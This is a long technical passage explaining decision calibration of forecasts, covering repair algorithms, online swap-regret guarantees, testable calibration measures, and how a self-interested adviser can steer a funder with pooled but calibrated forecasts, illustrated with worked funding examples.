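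| Projects | Old forecast | Successes | Mean error | New forecast | Funder's new action | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | reject | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 30 | +0.75 | 0.75 | fund | +20 |

The funder goes from losing 60 to earning 20, and the mean squared error of the forecasts falls from 0.45 to 0.075. The initial error was 0.45 because the squared error was 0.25 for each of the 60 failures and 1 for each of the 30 successes.

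In any group, the mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their mean. Shifting the group's forecasts by the mean error removes the squared mean and leaves the variance unchanged. The total fall in squared error is the sum of each group's share of the cases times its squared mean error, which here is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.5625 = 0.375. Moving an invalid forecast to the nearest point in the valid range reduces the squared error further, since the outcome always lies in that range.

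This also explains why the loop has to end. As long as it continues, the total error is above ε, and Zhao and colleagues show that each round then reduces the squared error by at least ε²/*K*. The squared error starts at a limited value and can't fall below zero, so there are at most on the order of *K*/ε² rounds. (For sharp cuts one can drop the *K*. The parts' shares add up to 1, so the average of the squared mean errors is at least the square of the average, and the fall is at least ε². In the example the total error was 0.6, and the fall of 0.375 is just above 0.36.)

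One round isn't always enough, because the shifted forecasts can lead to different actions. Suppose an adviser forecasts 0.9 for 10 projects, of which 9 succeed, 0.6 for 30 projects, of which 10 succeed, and 0 for 60 projects, which all fail. The funder funds the first 40 projects and loses 2. The forecasts for those 40 are too high by 0.2 on average, so the first round lowers them to 0.7 and 0.4. The funder now funds only the 10 projects at 0.7 and earns 8, but 0.7 is too low for them. The second round raises it back to 0.9 and lowers 0.4 to about 0.38. After that, the funder's actions stop changing, and the remaining rounds only make small corrections to the forecasts for rejected projects.

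These exact results apply to the data used for the repair. On new cases from the same population, Zhao and colleagues guarantee an error of at most ε + λ and a rise in squared error of at most λ, where λ shrinks as the sample grows. Other methods are needed when an adversary chooses the sequence of events. The repair also assumes that the adviser keeps making the same errors. If the deceptive adviser learns that the funder now reads 0.5 as 0 and 0 as 0.75, the adviser can swap the labels, which makes the old correction useless or harmful.

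The repair also can't recover information that the forecasts never contained. The honest adviser's forecasts earned the funder +30, and the repaired ones earn +20. The difference comes from 10 failures that the deceptive adviser gave the same forecast as the 30 successes. The repair shifts all 40 forecasts by the same amount, so it can't separate the failures from the successes.

A more common repair is isotonic regression, which replaces the forecasts with the best-fitting set of values that never reverses their order. The deceptive adviser gives higher forecasts to the projects with the lower success rate, so the best fit without reversing the order is a forecast of 0.3 for all 100 projects. The funder then rejects everything and earns 0. With the repair by action, the funder earns +20 because that repair can reverse the adviser's ranking.

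Isotonic regression has a strong guarantee if the original forecasts rank cases roughly correctly. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) study how much any decision-maker could gain by remapping forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes before acting on them. They prove that isotonic regression does about as well as the best order-preserving remapping, for every bounded payoff function at the same time.

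They also show which remappings an auditor can check. If the decision-maker may use any remapping at all, no finite sample is large enough to estimate the possible gain. This remains true even if the remapping must be gradual, so that nearby forecasts stay close together, because a gradual remapping can still oscillate slightly around a funder's threshold, crossing it any number of times and changing the action each time.

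An auditor can estimate the gain from remappings that preserve the forecasts' order, and from others that don't cross any threshold too often. For example, with forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.05, the original funder could have raised the payoff from +14 to +24 by funding only the projects at 0.6. That rule belongs to the second group because it reverses part of the ranking but funds projects in a single interval of forecasts. This kind of audit can therefore find it, although the check by action can't.

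### How the repair did on images

The experiments in the 2021 paper used image classifiers. The first was on HAM10000, the collection of about 10,000 skin-lesion images behind the hospital example. Zhao and colleagues trained a neural network that was right about 90% of the time. They set aside about 15% of the images to repair its forecasts and 10% to test the result. For the main results, they used three actions and 500 random loss functions, with every entry drawn from a normal distribution. For each function, they compared the loss implied by the forecasts with the real loss.

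They compared their repair with two standard methods. Temperature scaling raises or lowers the confidence of all forecasts using a single factor, and Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible adjustment to the whole list of class probabilities. Every method worked better after temperature scaling, so they always applied it first.

The repair reduced both the average and the worst gap between implied and real loss more than Dirichlet calibration did. It took about five rounds, far fewer than the theory allows. The real loss fell slightly, accuracy rose by 0.40 percentage points, and the squared error fell by 0.010. With five actions instead of three, overfitting began sooner, meaning that further rounds improved the forecasts on the repair images but no longer on the test images.

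The second experiment used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with ready-made classifiers and between 10 and 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues used 40,000 images for the repair and 10,000 for testing. With 1,000 classes, the repair still reduced the gap, but by less than with fewer classes, and it needed more rounds and overfitted more easily. Accuracy rose by 0.30 points on average. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 classes but did much worse as the number grew, and at 1,000 classes its gap was too large to fit on the paper's chart.

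Another experiment used clean photographs to repair a classifier and artificially corrupted ones to test it. The repair still improved both the decisions and the estimates of their loss. The theory doesn't guarantee this, since the corrupted images come from a different population.

I think these results are better evidence that decision calibration helps people know the payoff in advance than that it leads to better decisions, because the estimates of loss improved clearly while the losses themselves improved only slightly. Random loss functions are also a strange substitute for medical stakes, since on average they make a missed melanoma no worse than an unnecessary check of a harmless mole. The hospital example, in which the repair nearly closed the gap, is more convincing on this point because it uses realistic losses, but it covers only one loss function and two actions.

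*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) continues work on calibration that takes users' payoffs into account. Many regression models trained to minimise squared error automatically have errors that are uncorrelated with their forecasts, which is a weaker property than decision calibration. Kiyani and colleagues derived the safest decision rule for using such forecasts without repairing them, and tested it on two datasets with a small neural network. The rule did better than the best response to the forecasts when the population changed in a way that preserved this property, and only slightly worse when the population stayed the same.

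A limited search found no test of decision calibration on language models. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a related experiment on three Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions and judged whether prompts were safe. The researchers measured accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. The original models and those trained with a form of reinforcement learning put most of their probabilities near 1 and were badly overconfident. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers had more spread-out probabilities and were better calibrated.

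Expected calibration error can miss a bias in the forecasts that lead to one of the two actions. Suppose a model labels 50 prompts unsafe and 50 safe, each with 90% confidence, and 40 of the first group and all 50 of the second are labeled correctly. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, so its expected calibration error is zero. But if a moderator blocks the prompts labeled unsafe, only 80% of the blocked prompts are actually unsafe. An audit by action would show this gap.

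### When payoffs are not linear in the outcome

The audit and the repair both compare means, which are not enough for the funder who gets paid only when a project's revenue exceeds 0.6. An adviser who knows about this funder can instead forecast the probability that revenue will exceed 0.6. The payoff is linear in that yes-or-no outcome, so the usual audit works again.

Doing this for many funders at once is harder. Suppose each funder values revenue fully up to some target and less beyond it, and the targets differ. The adviser would need to forecast a separate quantity for every possible target, so the list of quantities would be infinitely long. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, use this case as an example and ask whether it is possible to test or achieve decision calibration when the list is that long.

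When people play the exact best response, the number of cases needed for a test grows at least with the square root of *d*, the number of quantities on the list. The proof compares two worlds. In both, the adviser uses *d* different forecasts equally often, and every outcome misses its forecast by a small amount ε, either upwards or downwards. In the first world, a new coin toss decides the direction each time, so the errors average out and the forecasts are fully calibrated. In the second, a single toss for each of the *d* forecasts decides the direction of every miss from that forecast.

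In the second world, the forecasts mislead some decision-makers. The *d* forecasts are arranged so that a flat boundary can split them into any two groups. Some decision-maker therefore takes one action on exactly the forecasts that err upwards and another on the rest, so the errors don't cancel for that person. But an auditor can't tell the worlds apart until some forecast occurs twice, which takes on the order of √*d* cases, as with shared birthdays.

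For a list of 1,000 quantities, the square root is only about 32, so the result is no obstacle. But when the list is infinite, no number of cases is enough. The result is about testing and does not rule out learning decision-calibrated forecasts, since an adviser can give the overall mean every time. But all known repair methods with a guarantee audit the forecasts in each round, so these methods have the same problem.

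Tang, Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a smooth best response. The decision-maker chooses at random, with the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff), instead of always taking the best action. Economists call this quantal response and use it to describe people who make more mistakes when the options have similar expected payoffs. A larger β means fewer mistakes. With β = 10, our funder would fund a project with a forecast of 0.5 half the time, one with 0.6 about 88% of the time, and one with 0.9 almost always.

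Smooth response blocks the construction in the proof. To split *d* forecasts arbitrarily with payoffs of limited size, a decision-maker has to be nearly indifferent about all of them. In the proof, the payoff advantage of the better action shrinks like 1/√*d*. Someone who plays the exact best response always takes the better action, however small its advantage. With 10,000 quantities, the advantage is about 0.005, and a smooth decision-maker with β = 10 takes the better action only 51% of the time. The errors then almost cancel within each action, leaving little bias for the auditor to miss.

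Under smooth best response, the number of cases needed for the audit and the repair no longer depends on the length of the list. The adviser also doesn't have to publish an infinite list of forecasts, because a user can submit a payoff function and an action and get back an expected payoff. The adviser computes this as a weighted sum of what the action would have earned with past outcomes. This lets the adviser distinguish between cases with the same mean revenue. For the funder who needs revenue above 0.6, equal weights on past revenues of 0 and 1 give a 50% chance of getting paid, while equal weights on two past revenues of 0.5 give no chance.

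Choosing at random lowers the expected payoff compared with the exact best response. Tang, Wu and colleagues use a bound of (log |*A*| + 1)/β on this loss, where |*A*| is the number of actions. For two actions and β = 10, the bound is 0.17 per project. The funder's true loss is much smaller, at most 0.028, because mistakes are common only when the two actions have similar expected payoffs. Raising β reduces the loss further, but the number of audit cases their guarantee requires grows with the fourth power of β, so going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by 10,000.

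The method still relies on a search for the worst payoff functions, and Tang, Wu and colleagues assume that some procedure can do this search. Their guarantee covers only people who choose in this random way. In the second world of the proof, when *d* is large, the forecasts would usually come close to passing the smooth test but would still be biased for someone who always takes the better action.

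## What can a forecaster promise to people whose stakes it does not know?

Forecasts that are safe for one funder can harm another. Suppose the original funder and a more cautious one act on the same forecasts for 100 projects. Like the original funder, the cautious one gains 1 from a funded success, but it loses 3 on a funded failure. Its expected payoff from funding is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is at least 0 only if the forecast *p* is 0.75 or more.

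| Projects | Forecast | Successes | Original funder | Cautious funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.9 | 12 | fund, +4 | fund, −12 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 18 | fund, +16 | reject, 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | reject, 0 | reject, 0 |
| 100 | | 30 | +20 | −12 |

The forecasts are decision calibrated for the original funder, because they imply 30 successes among the 40 funded projects and 30 of those projects succeed. The cautious funder funds only the 20 projects forecast at 0.9 and expects to earn 12, but loses 12.

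An adviser who knew both funders' thresholds could check and repair the forecasts at each one. But a weather service or a company that sells medical risk scores has users whose payoffs it will never learn. Full calibration would protect all of them, but it is slow to achieve. The alternatives differ in which users they protect and which mistakes they rule out.

### Forecasts for any sequence of outcomes

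The repair loop described earlier is fitted to a batch of old cases and works on new ones only if they come from the same population. Online forecasting drops that assumption. In each round, the forecaster assigns a probability to each possible forecast, draws a forecast according to those probabilities, announces it, and then learns the outcome. The outcome may depend on earlier rounds and on the forecaster's method, but not on the current random draw. A guarantee in this setting therefore holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

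The random draw is as necessary here as for full calibration. Without it, an adversary could make every funded project fail and every rejected one succeed, giving the original funder a swap regret of 1 per project.

### A promise to everyone on a list

*High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* contains an algorithm for a forecaster who has a list of decision-makers and knows their payoffs. It works as follows:

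1. For each person and each action, keep a running total of forecast minus outcome over the rounds in which the forecast led that person to that action.
2. Give each total a weight, which is larger the further the total has moved from zero.
3. Choose a random forecast such that, whatever the outcome, the weighted totals are not expected to move further from zero.
4. Observe the outcome and update the totals.

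The two funders have two actions each, so the forecaster keeps four totals. If it forecasts several quantities, it keeps four totals for each.

Suppose only the original funder is on the list. So far, the forecasts have overstated the number of successes among the funded projects by 5 and understated the number among the rejected projects by 5. The forecaster now draws 0.5 or 0.49 with equal probability. If the project succeeds, a forecast of 0.5 reduces the overstatement to 4.5, and 0.49 increases the understatement to 5.51. If it fails, 0.5 increases the overstatement to 5.5, and 0.49 reduces the understatement to 4.51. In both cases the expected changes almost cancel. If the overstatement among funded projects had been larger, the forecaster would draw 0.49 more often. If the forecasts had been too low for both actions, the forecaster could announce 1, which can't make either error worse.

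Step 3 is always possible, apart from a small rounding error, by the earlier minimax argument. If a forecaster knew the chance of success, announcing it would make the expected error zero for every total at once.

The weights in step 2 come from a standard online learning method, which ensures that no single total can grow much faster than the weighted sum. Since step 3 keeps the weighted sum near zero, all the totals stay small. For an action that somebody takes *n* times in *T* rounds, the expected size of the total is at most about

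ln(2*dNT*) + √(*n* ln(2*dNT*)),

ignoring a constant factor, where *d* is the number of quantities and *N* is the number of pairs of a person and an action. Apart from the logarithm, this is the error that chance would produce even if the forecaster knew the true probabilities.

Adding people to the list reduces accuracy only slightly. With 10,000 projects and two funders, the formula gives an error bound of about 249 for an action taken 5,000 times, or 0.05 per use. With a million funders, the bound is about 374, or 0.075 per use. The forecaster's computing time grows much faster, because every round involves all the totals. The guarantee is weak for rare actions. For an action taken 100 times, the bound with two funders is 45, so the forecasts could be off by 0.45 on average.

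Low bias for each action implies low swap regret, by the earlier proof. With *K* actions per person, swap regret per round shrinks roughly like √(*K*/*T*), again ignoring logarithms.

Some people have too many actions for a forecaster to track separately. A driver in a network of *d* roads, for example, may have up to 2 to the power *d* routes. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* also covers such cases, but gives a weaker guarantee that no fixed route would have been better than the driver's choices. This guarantee can hold for all days together and for listed subsets of days, such as the rainy days on which the driver used a toll road.

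In the example with 0.5 and 0.49, the forecaster was only balancing old errors, which a blog post, *calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024), calls "clever posthoc error accounting". But a forecaster with a good model can still use it. With additional conditions, the same algorithm can produce forecasts whose squared error is about as low as that of the best model on a given list, or lower.

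### A promise to everyone

A forecaster may not have a list of the payoffs people face. For this case, Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, use the fact that expected payoffs are linear in the forecast. If funding is the best response to forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9, it is also the best response to every forecast in between. So when the forecast is a single probability, the forecasts that lead to any given action form an interval, whatever the person's payoffs.

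A short list of checks can therefore cover infinitely many payoff functions. For 10,000 rounds, Roth and Shi would use forecasts in steps of 0.01, which gives 101 possible forecasts and 5,151 intervals with endpoints among them. The forecaster uses the algorithm above with one running total per interval. The original funder's interval for funding is from 0.5 to 1 and the cautious funder's is from 0.75 to 1, so the algorithm protects both without any information about them. In the opening example, the forecasts from 0.75 to 1 predicted 18 successes in total, and 12 occurred.

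The resulting swap regret per round is at most about |*A*|√(ln *T*/*T*), where |*A*| is the number of actions, up to a constant that depends on how strongly payoffs respond to the outcome. Total swap regret over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can make it grow more slowly, even for a single decision-maker with known payoffs.

Full calibration can't match this rate. Foster and Vohra's original method has a total calibration error of order *T*^(2/3). Dagan and colleagues (2025) lowered the exponent, but their proof doesn't specify by how much (*Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, 2026). Qiao and Valiant (2021) proved that an adversary can force an error of order *T*^0.528, and *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives a later lower bound of *T*^0.54389. The best possible exponent is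 therefore between 0.544 and 0.667, which rules out √*T*.

A single forecast value is also an interval, so forecasts with no bias at all on any interval would be fully calibrated. The two requirements differ in how they add up small errors. Suppose a forecaster uses 100 different values 100 times each. Even if the forecasts are the true probabilities, chance can easily make the number of successes at each value differ from the number forecast by about 4. Full calibration adds up these errors without regard to sign, which gives a total of up to about 400. Over an interval, errors in opposite directions cancel, and the total for all 10,000 rounds is typically no more than about 50. Only this smaller total affects a person who takes the same action throughout the interval.

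Roth and Shi's bound grows with the number of actions, so it guarantees nothing to someone with thousands of actions and only a million forecasts. Hu and Wu (2024) removed this dependence in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*. Their measure, the calibration decision loss, is the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if the forecaster replaced each forecast value with the success rate at that value. In the opening example, this correction would swap the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, and the cautious funder would earn 12 instead of losing 12. This gain of 24 is larger than the funder's swap regret of 12, because swapping actions can't separate the projects forecast at 0.6 from the certain failures. Hu and Wu's online method keeps the measure below a constant times log *T*/√*T* per round, for any number of actions. This beats the lower bound for full calibration because many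 forecast errors don't affect any particular person much. If a forecast of 0.4 should have been 0.2 and one of 0.6 should have been 0.8, the average calibration error is 0.2, but someone with a threshold of 0.5 loses nothing.

### Is it enough to beat every fixed action?

Before these results, Kleinberg and colleagues had made a weaker promise to unknown decision-makers in *U-Calibration* (2023). They promised to limit external regret, which is the most a person could have gained in hindsight by taking the same action in every round. Over *T* rounds, their method keeps total external regret to order √*T* for everyone with bounded payoffs.

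A funder who can only fund or reject projects needs no guarantee stronger than doing at least as well as the better of always funding and always rejecting. This funder can have swap regret in two ways. If the funded projects lost money overall, always rejecting would have been better. If the rejected projects would have earned money overall, always funding would have been better. So if neither fixed action would have been an improvement, no swap would have been either.

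This equivalence fails when there is a third action. Hu and Wu use forecasts of 1/4 for cases in which the event never happens and 3/4 for equally many in which it always happens. These forecasts have zero U-calibration error, although each is off by a quarter. Suppose there are 50 projects of each kind, and the original funder can also run a pilot, which earns 0.6 if the project would succeed and loses 0.1 if it would fail.

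| Action | Expected payoff at 1/4 | Expected payoff at 3/4 | Actual payoff if used for all 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Pilot | +0.075 | +0.425 | +25 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The funder pilots the 50 failures, losing 5, and funds the 50 successes, gaining 50. The total of +45 is more than any fixed action would have earned, so the funder has no external regret. But it does have swap regret, because rejecting the projects it piloted would have saved 5.

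For a single probability, a forecaster now has little reason to settle for the weaker promise, because Hu and Wu's rate differs from that of Kleinberg and colleagues only by a logarithmic factor.

### Forecasts of several quantities

Intervals no longer suffice if the adviser forecasts two quantities, such as a project's revenue and its effect on jobs. The forecasts that lead to an action then form a convex region, which Roth and Shi represent by a polygon on a grid. With *m* steps along each side of the grid, the logarithm of the number of polygons grows like *m*^(2/3). The algorithm's bias per round grows with the square root of this logarithm, so it is about *m*^(1/3)/√*T*, while rounding to the grid adds an error of about 1/*m*. The two are equal when *m* is *T*^(3/8), which gives a total swap regret of order *T*^(5/8).

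With three or more quantities there are too many convex regions to list, so Roth and Shi round all payoffs to a grid and list payoff functions instead. This requires an upper limit on the number of actions. The rounding may also leave some people unprotected, because a guarantee for one set of payoffs may not hold for somebody with nearly the same ones.

Forecasts can be unbiased for one person and still mislead another whose payoffs are almost the same. Suppose it rains on half the days, and a forecaster announces a 49.99% chance of rain before every rainy day and 50.01% before every dry day. Someone who carries an umbrella at 49.99% or above carries it every day. For this person the forecasts are unbiased, since the average forecast is 50% and it rains on half the days. A second person, whose payoffs differ from the first person's by at most about 0.0002, carries an umbrella only at 50%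 or above, and so has it on all the dry days and none of the rainy ones.

Smooth best response closes the gap, because people who use it behave almost the same at forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, and people with similar payoffs behave alike. For these people, Roth and Shi get total swap regret of order *T*^(2/3), whatever the number of quantities. They recover √*T* if people instead round their own payoffs to the grid and then play the exact best response, but they consider this assumption less realistic.

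The table compares these growth rates, leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on the number of actions.

| Guarantee | Total error after *T* rounds | After a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Swap regret, one quantity | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |
| Swap regret, two quantities | *T*^(5/8) | 5,600 |
| Swap regret, any number of quantities, smooth best response | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Full calibration, one quantity, lower bound | *T*^0.544 | 1,800 |
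| Full calibration, one quantity, Foster and Vohra's method | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Full calibration, ten quantities, best rate that Roth and Shi cite | *T*^(20/21) | 518,000 |

The difference is largest with ten quantities, where the error for full calibration is about half the number of rounds, so even a million forecasts give almost no assurance. But Roth and Shi's methods also become impractical as quantities are added, because computing time grows exponentially with the number of quantities. In 2024, they named finding an efficient method as the main open problem.

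### Why a safe measure is hard to estimate

The online guarantees apply to a forecaster who follows a particular algorithm. When a company offers someone forecasts, that person may have only a sample of old forecasts and outcomes from which to compute a limit on their own swap regret. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls a measure actionable if it provides such a limit and testable if it can be estimated from a finite sample.

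Smooth calibration error is testable. It is the largest average error possible when each forecast's error is multiplied by a weight that depends on the forecast. The weights must lie between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than the forecast does. A forecaster can keep this error small online without randomising. Over *T* forecasts, the best methods known have a total error of order √*T*, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) addresses the gap between this and an older lower bound of *T*^(1/3).

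But a small smooth calibration error doesn't protect a person who uses a sharp threshold. In the rain example, the weights at 49.99% and 50.01% can differ by at most 0.0002, so the errors on wet and dry days nearly cancel. The smooth calibration error is about 0.00005, but the person with a threshold of 50% is wrong every day.

Hu and Wu's measure would expose this forecaster, but no sample is large enough to estimate it. Bairaktari and colleagues prove this with a decision-maker who chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1 and gets a payoff of 1 − (*a* − *y*)², where *y* is the outcome. The best response is to repeat the forecast. Suppose the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample, practically every forecast occurs only once, so practically every action does too. In hindsight, each action can therefore be swapped for the actual outcome, 0 or 1.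 Every action was at least 1/3 away from the outcome, so the swaps gain at least 1/9 per case, however large the sample. A measure that limits swap regret on every set of data must therefore be at least 1/9 on this sample, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

This argument needs a person with very many actions. The two funders have only two actions, and a swap has to treat all funded projects alike, so chance can create much less regret. An auditor can accurately measure the bias above every threshold with a moderate sample. Roth and Shi show that swap regret is at most a constant times the number of actions times the largest bias on any interval. In the rain example, forecasts of 50% or more are too high by about 50 points on half of all days, so this check would find the bias immediately.

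Counting only the changes that preserve the order of the forecasts makes the loss testable for people with many actions, as described earlier, but it can miss much of the loss. In the opening example, the cautious funder could gain 24 by treating projects forecast at 0.6 as better than those forecast at 0.9, but at most 12 without reversing the order.

### Rounding the forecast before acting on it

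Bairaktari and colleagues count every swap and instead change how the decision-maker responds. The decision-maker randomly rounds the forecast to a multiple of 1/*m*, leaving its average unchanged, then plays the best response to the rounded value. With *m* = 8, for example, a forecast of 0.55 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0.625 with probability 0.4.

With the same rounding, the rain forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01% both become 50% more than 99.9% of the time. The person with a threshold of 50% now carries an umbrella almost every day and is right half the time instead of never. Someone who had studied the record could be right every day by doing the opposite of what the unrounded forecasts suggest. Rounding removes the information needed to do this, but it also prevents the harm from following the unrounded forecasts.

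Rounding protects people because the audit applies the same rounding. Just moving the sharp thresholds to other places would achieve little. The auditor rounds all the forecasts, estimates the worst loss that anyone could suffer from the rounded values, and subtracts a small allowance for rounding so that perfectly calibrated forecasts score zero. Rounding leaves only *m* + 1 different forecasts, so each can occur many times in the sample.

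A coarse grid loses detail, and a fine one leaves too few cases at each value. Bairaktari and colleagues try *m* = 2, 4, 8 and so on, and choose the grid for which the larger of the estimated loss and 1/*m* is smallest. This smallest value is their measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss. If it is at most α, then a person who rounds to a matching grid has a swap regret of at most 4α, for any payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions. A value of 0.02 would limit the original funder's swap regret to 0.08 per project, or 8 over 100 projects. (This funder's payoffs fit the range after one adds 1 to the payoff of both actions whenever a project fails, which doesn't affect regret.)

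Here is how the measures compare. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Measure | Protection against swap regret | Cases needed to estimate it within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | full, with exact best response | no number is enough |
| Smooth calibration error | none | 10,000 |
| Square root of the smooth calibration error | full, with an adjusted response | 100 million |
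| Largest bias above any threshold | weaker for people with more actions | 10,000 |
| Average calibration error after rounding | full, with rounding | 1 million |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | full, with rounding | 10,000 |

The new measure needs fewer cases than the average calibration error because it doesn't add up errors across every forecast value. As in Hu and Wu's analysis, chance errors far from a person's threshold rarely change what that person should do. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure with full protection can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor.

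If the constant were 1, including that logarithm would raise the number of cases needed from 10,000 to about 2 million, which is more than the older measure needs. So we can't tell from the formulas which measure is better for samples of a practical size. The experiments are more encouraging, since the new measure varied least from sample to sample in most settings. Unlike the measure of bias above thresholds, it also continued to track swap regret when the best correction reversed the order of the forecasts.

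Everyone who relies on this guarantee has to round in the prescribed way, and the theory covers only the probability of a single yes-or-no event. An auditor who knows that the users have few actions can instead check every threshold, which is simpler and lets the users keep playing their exact best response.

Auditing an adviser can also give the adviser a reason to forecast dishonestly. Suppose the original funder considers 100 projects that each have an independent 50% chance of success, and 30 of the first 50 succeed by luck. An honest adviser continues to forecast 0.5, so the forecasts imply 50 successes in total, while the expected number is now 55. An adviser who forecasts 0.6 for the remaining projects implies 55 successes and can expect to look unbiased among the funded projects, although each remaining project still has a 50% chance. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration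 Measures* studies this incentive. Under earlier measures that protect decisions, honest forecasts of *T* independent outcomes can have a total error of order √*T*, while dishonest forecasts can reduce the error to almost zero. The paper proposes subsampled step calibration, which still protects decision-makers and under which lying about independent outcomes can reduce the expected error by at most a constant factor.

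## Can an adviser still steer choices under decision calibration?

An adviser can still steer a funder who checks for decision calibration, but only by withholding detail. Forecasting 0.5 for 60 failures no longer works, because none of those projects succeed. But the adviser can give a mix of successes and failures the same forecast, choosing the mix so that its success rate matches the forecast.

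Of the same 100 projects, 30 will succeed. The adviser knows which ones and collects a fee for every project the funder funds. The adviser now forecasts 0.5 for all 30 successes and 30 of the failures, and 0 for the other 40 failures.

| Forecasts | Projects funded | Successes among them | Funder's payoff | Calibration checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the 30 successes, 0 for the rest | 30 | 30 | +30 | average, by action, full |
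| 0.5 for 60 failures, 0 for the rest | 60 | 0 | −60 | average only |
| 0.5 for 30 successes and 30 failures, 0 for the rest | 60 | 30 | 0 | average, by action, full |

Half of the projects forecast at 0.5 succeed, and none of those forecast at 0 do, so the pooled forecasts pass all three checks. The funder has no swap regret either, because rejecting the 60 projects would also have earned 0, and funding the other 40 would have lost 40. But an honest adviser would have earned the funder 30 more. We can call such forecasts coarse, because they are accurate about each group but pool cases the adviser could have told apart.

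This adviser can earn at most 60 fees with decision-calibrated forecasts. The funder funds a project only if its forecast is at least 0.5, so the mean forecast among funded projects is also at least 0.5. Under decision calibration, their success rate equals that mean, so at least half of them succeed. Since only 30 projects would succeed, the funder can fund at most 60.

Average calibration also limited the adviser to 60 fees, so the stricter check doesn't cost the adviser anything. It benefits the funder, because the adviser now has to include all 30 successes to reach 60 fees. The funder then breaks even instead of losing up to 60.

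The adviser gains less if it knows less. Suppose it can only tell that 40 projects have a 60% chance of success and the other 60 have a 10% chance. Honest forecasts earn it 40 fees and give the funder an expected payoff of 8. The adviser can instead pool the 40 stronger projects with 10 weaker ones and forecast 50% for all of them, which is correct on average. It then earns 50 fees, and the funder's expected payoff falls to 0. If the adviser knows only that 30% of all projects succeed, it can't pick out stronger projects to pool with weaker ones, and it collects no fees.

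### Why full calibration would not help

An adviser facing one decision-maker with known payoffs can achieve exactly the same results under full calibration as under decision calibration. The pooled forecasts in the example, for instance, are already fully calibrated.

The proof uses the merging step described earlier, which replaces all the forecasts that lead to an action with their mean. This makes decision-calibrated forecasts fully calibrated. It also leaves every action unchanged, because the forecasts for which an action is a best response form a convex region, which contains the mean of the merged forecasts. If the chosen action ties with another at the mean, the two must tie at every forecast in the group, because the chosen action's advantage is never negative and so can average zero only if it is always zero. A decision-maker who ranks tied actions in a fixed order therefore still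 makes the same choice.

Since every action stays the same, so do everyone's payoffs. Fully calibrated forecasts are also always decision calibrated, so the adviser's highest possible payoff is the same under both conditions. Zhao and colleagues observed this for forecasts without random choices, and Tang and colleagues extended it to advisers who randomise.

Full calibration requires more data than decision calibration but gives no additional protection against steering. One condition for this conclusion is that the adviser cares only about actions and outcomes. An adviser who also gains from sounding precise would lose something when forecasts merge.

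Second, the forecasts must have only one user. In the earlier example with two funders, 12 of the 20 projects forecast at 0.9 succeeded, as did 18 of the 20 forecast at 0.6. The cautious funder had a net loss of 12. If both groups had been forecast at 0.75, that funder would have funded all 40 projects and broken even. Forecasts calibrated for one person's decisions can harm someone else in a way that full calibration prevents.

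### Calibrated forecasts as persuasion

Economists study this kind of influence in the theory of Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits to a rule for what to reveal in each situation. The receiver knows the rule and the prior probability of each situation, works out what the message implies, and takes the best action. In the funding example, the sender could call every success and a random three in seven of the failures "promising". A funder who knew this rule and the 30% success rate would calculate that half of the "promising" projects succeed, and would fund them.

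The theory requires the adviser to stick to the rule and the decision-maker to know the prior. Jain and Perchet show that a calibration test can replace both assumptions. In their model, an adviser who knows how the outcomes arise states a probability every day. The decision-maker knows nothing in advance and checks the record for full calibration. While the record passes, he acts as if each forecast were correct. When it fails, he switches to an action that hurts the adviser, such as buying nothing from an analyst who works on commission, until the record passes again. The permitted error shrinks over time, but slowly enough that an honest adviser fails only a finite number of times. If the punishment is severe enough, the adviser's best strategy passes the test in the long run.

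Jain and Perchet then work out which forecasts can pass when the process is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistical pattern does not drift and can be learned from one long history. A distribution of forecasts can pass if and only if it is a mean-preserving contraction of the honest distribution. An adviser makes such a contraction by grouping cases with different honest forecasts and giving every case in the group the average honest forecast.

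In their example, scaled here to 100 days, the honest forecast is 25% on 50 days, 50% on 25 days, and 75% on 25 days. The adviser earns 1 on each day with a forecast of 50% and nothing on other days, so an honest adviser earns 25. The adviser can instead merge all 25 days at 75% with 25 of the days at 25%. These 50 days have an average chance of 50%, so the adviser can truthfully forecast 50% on these days as well as the original 25, and earn 75.

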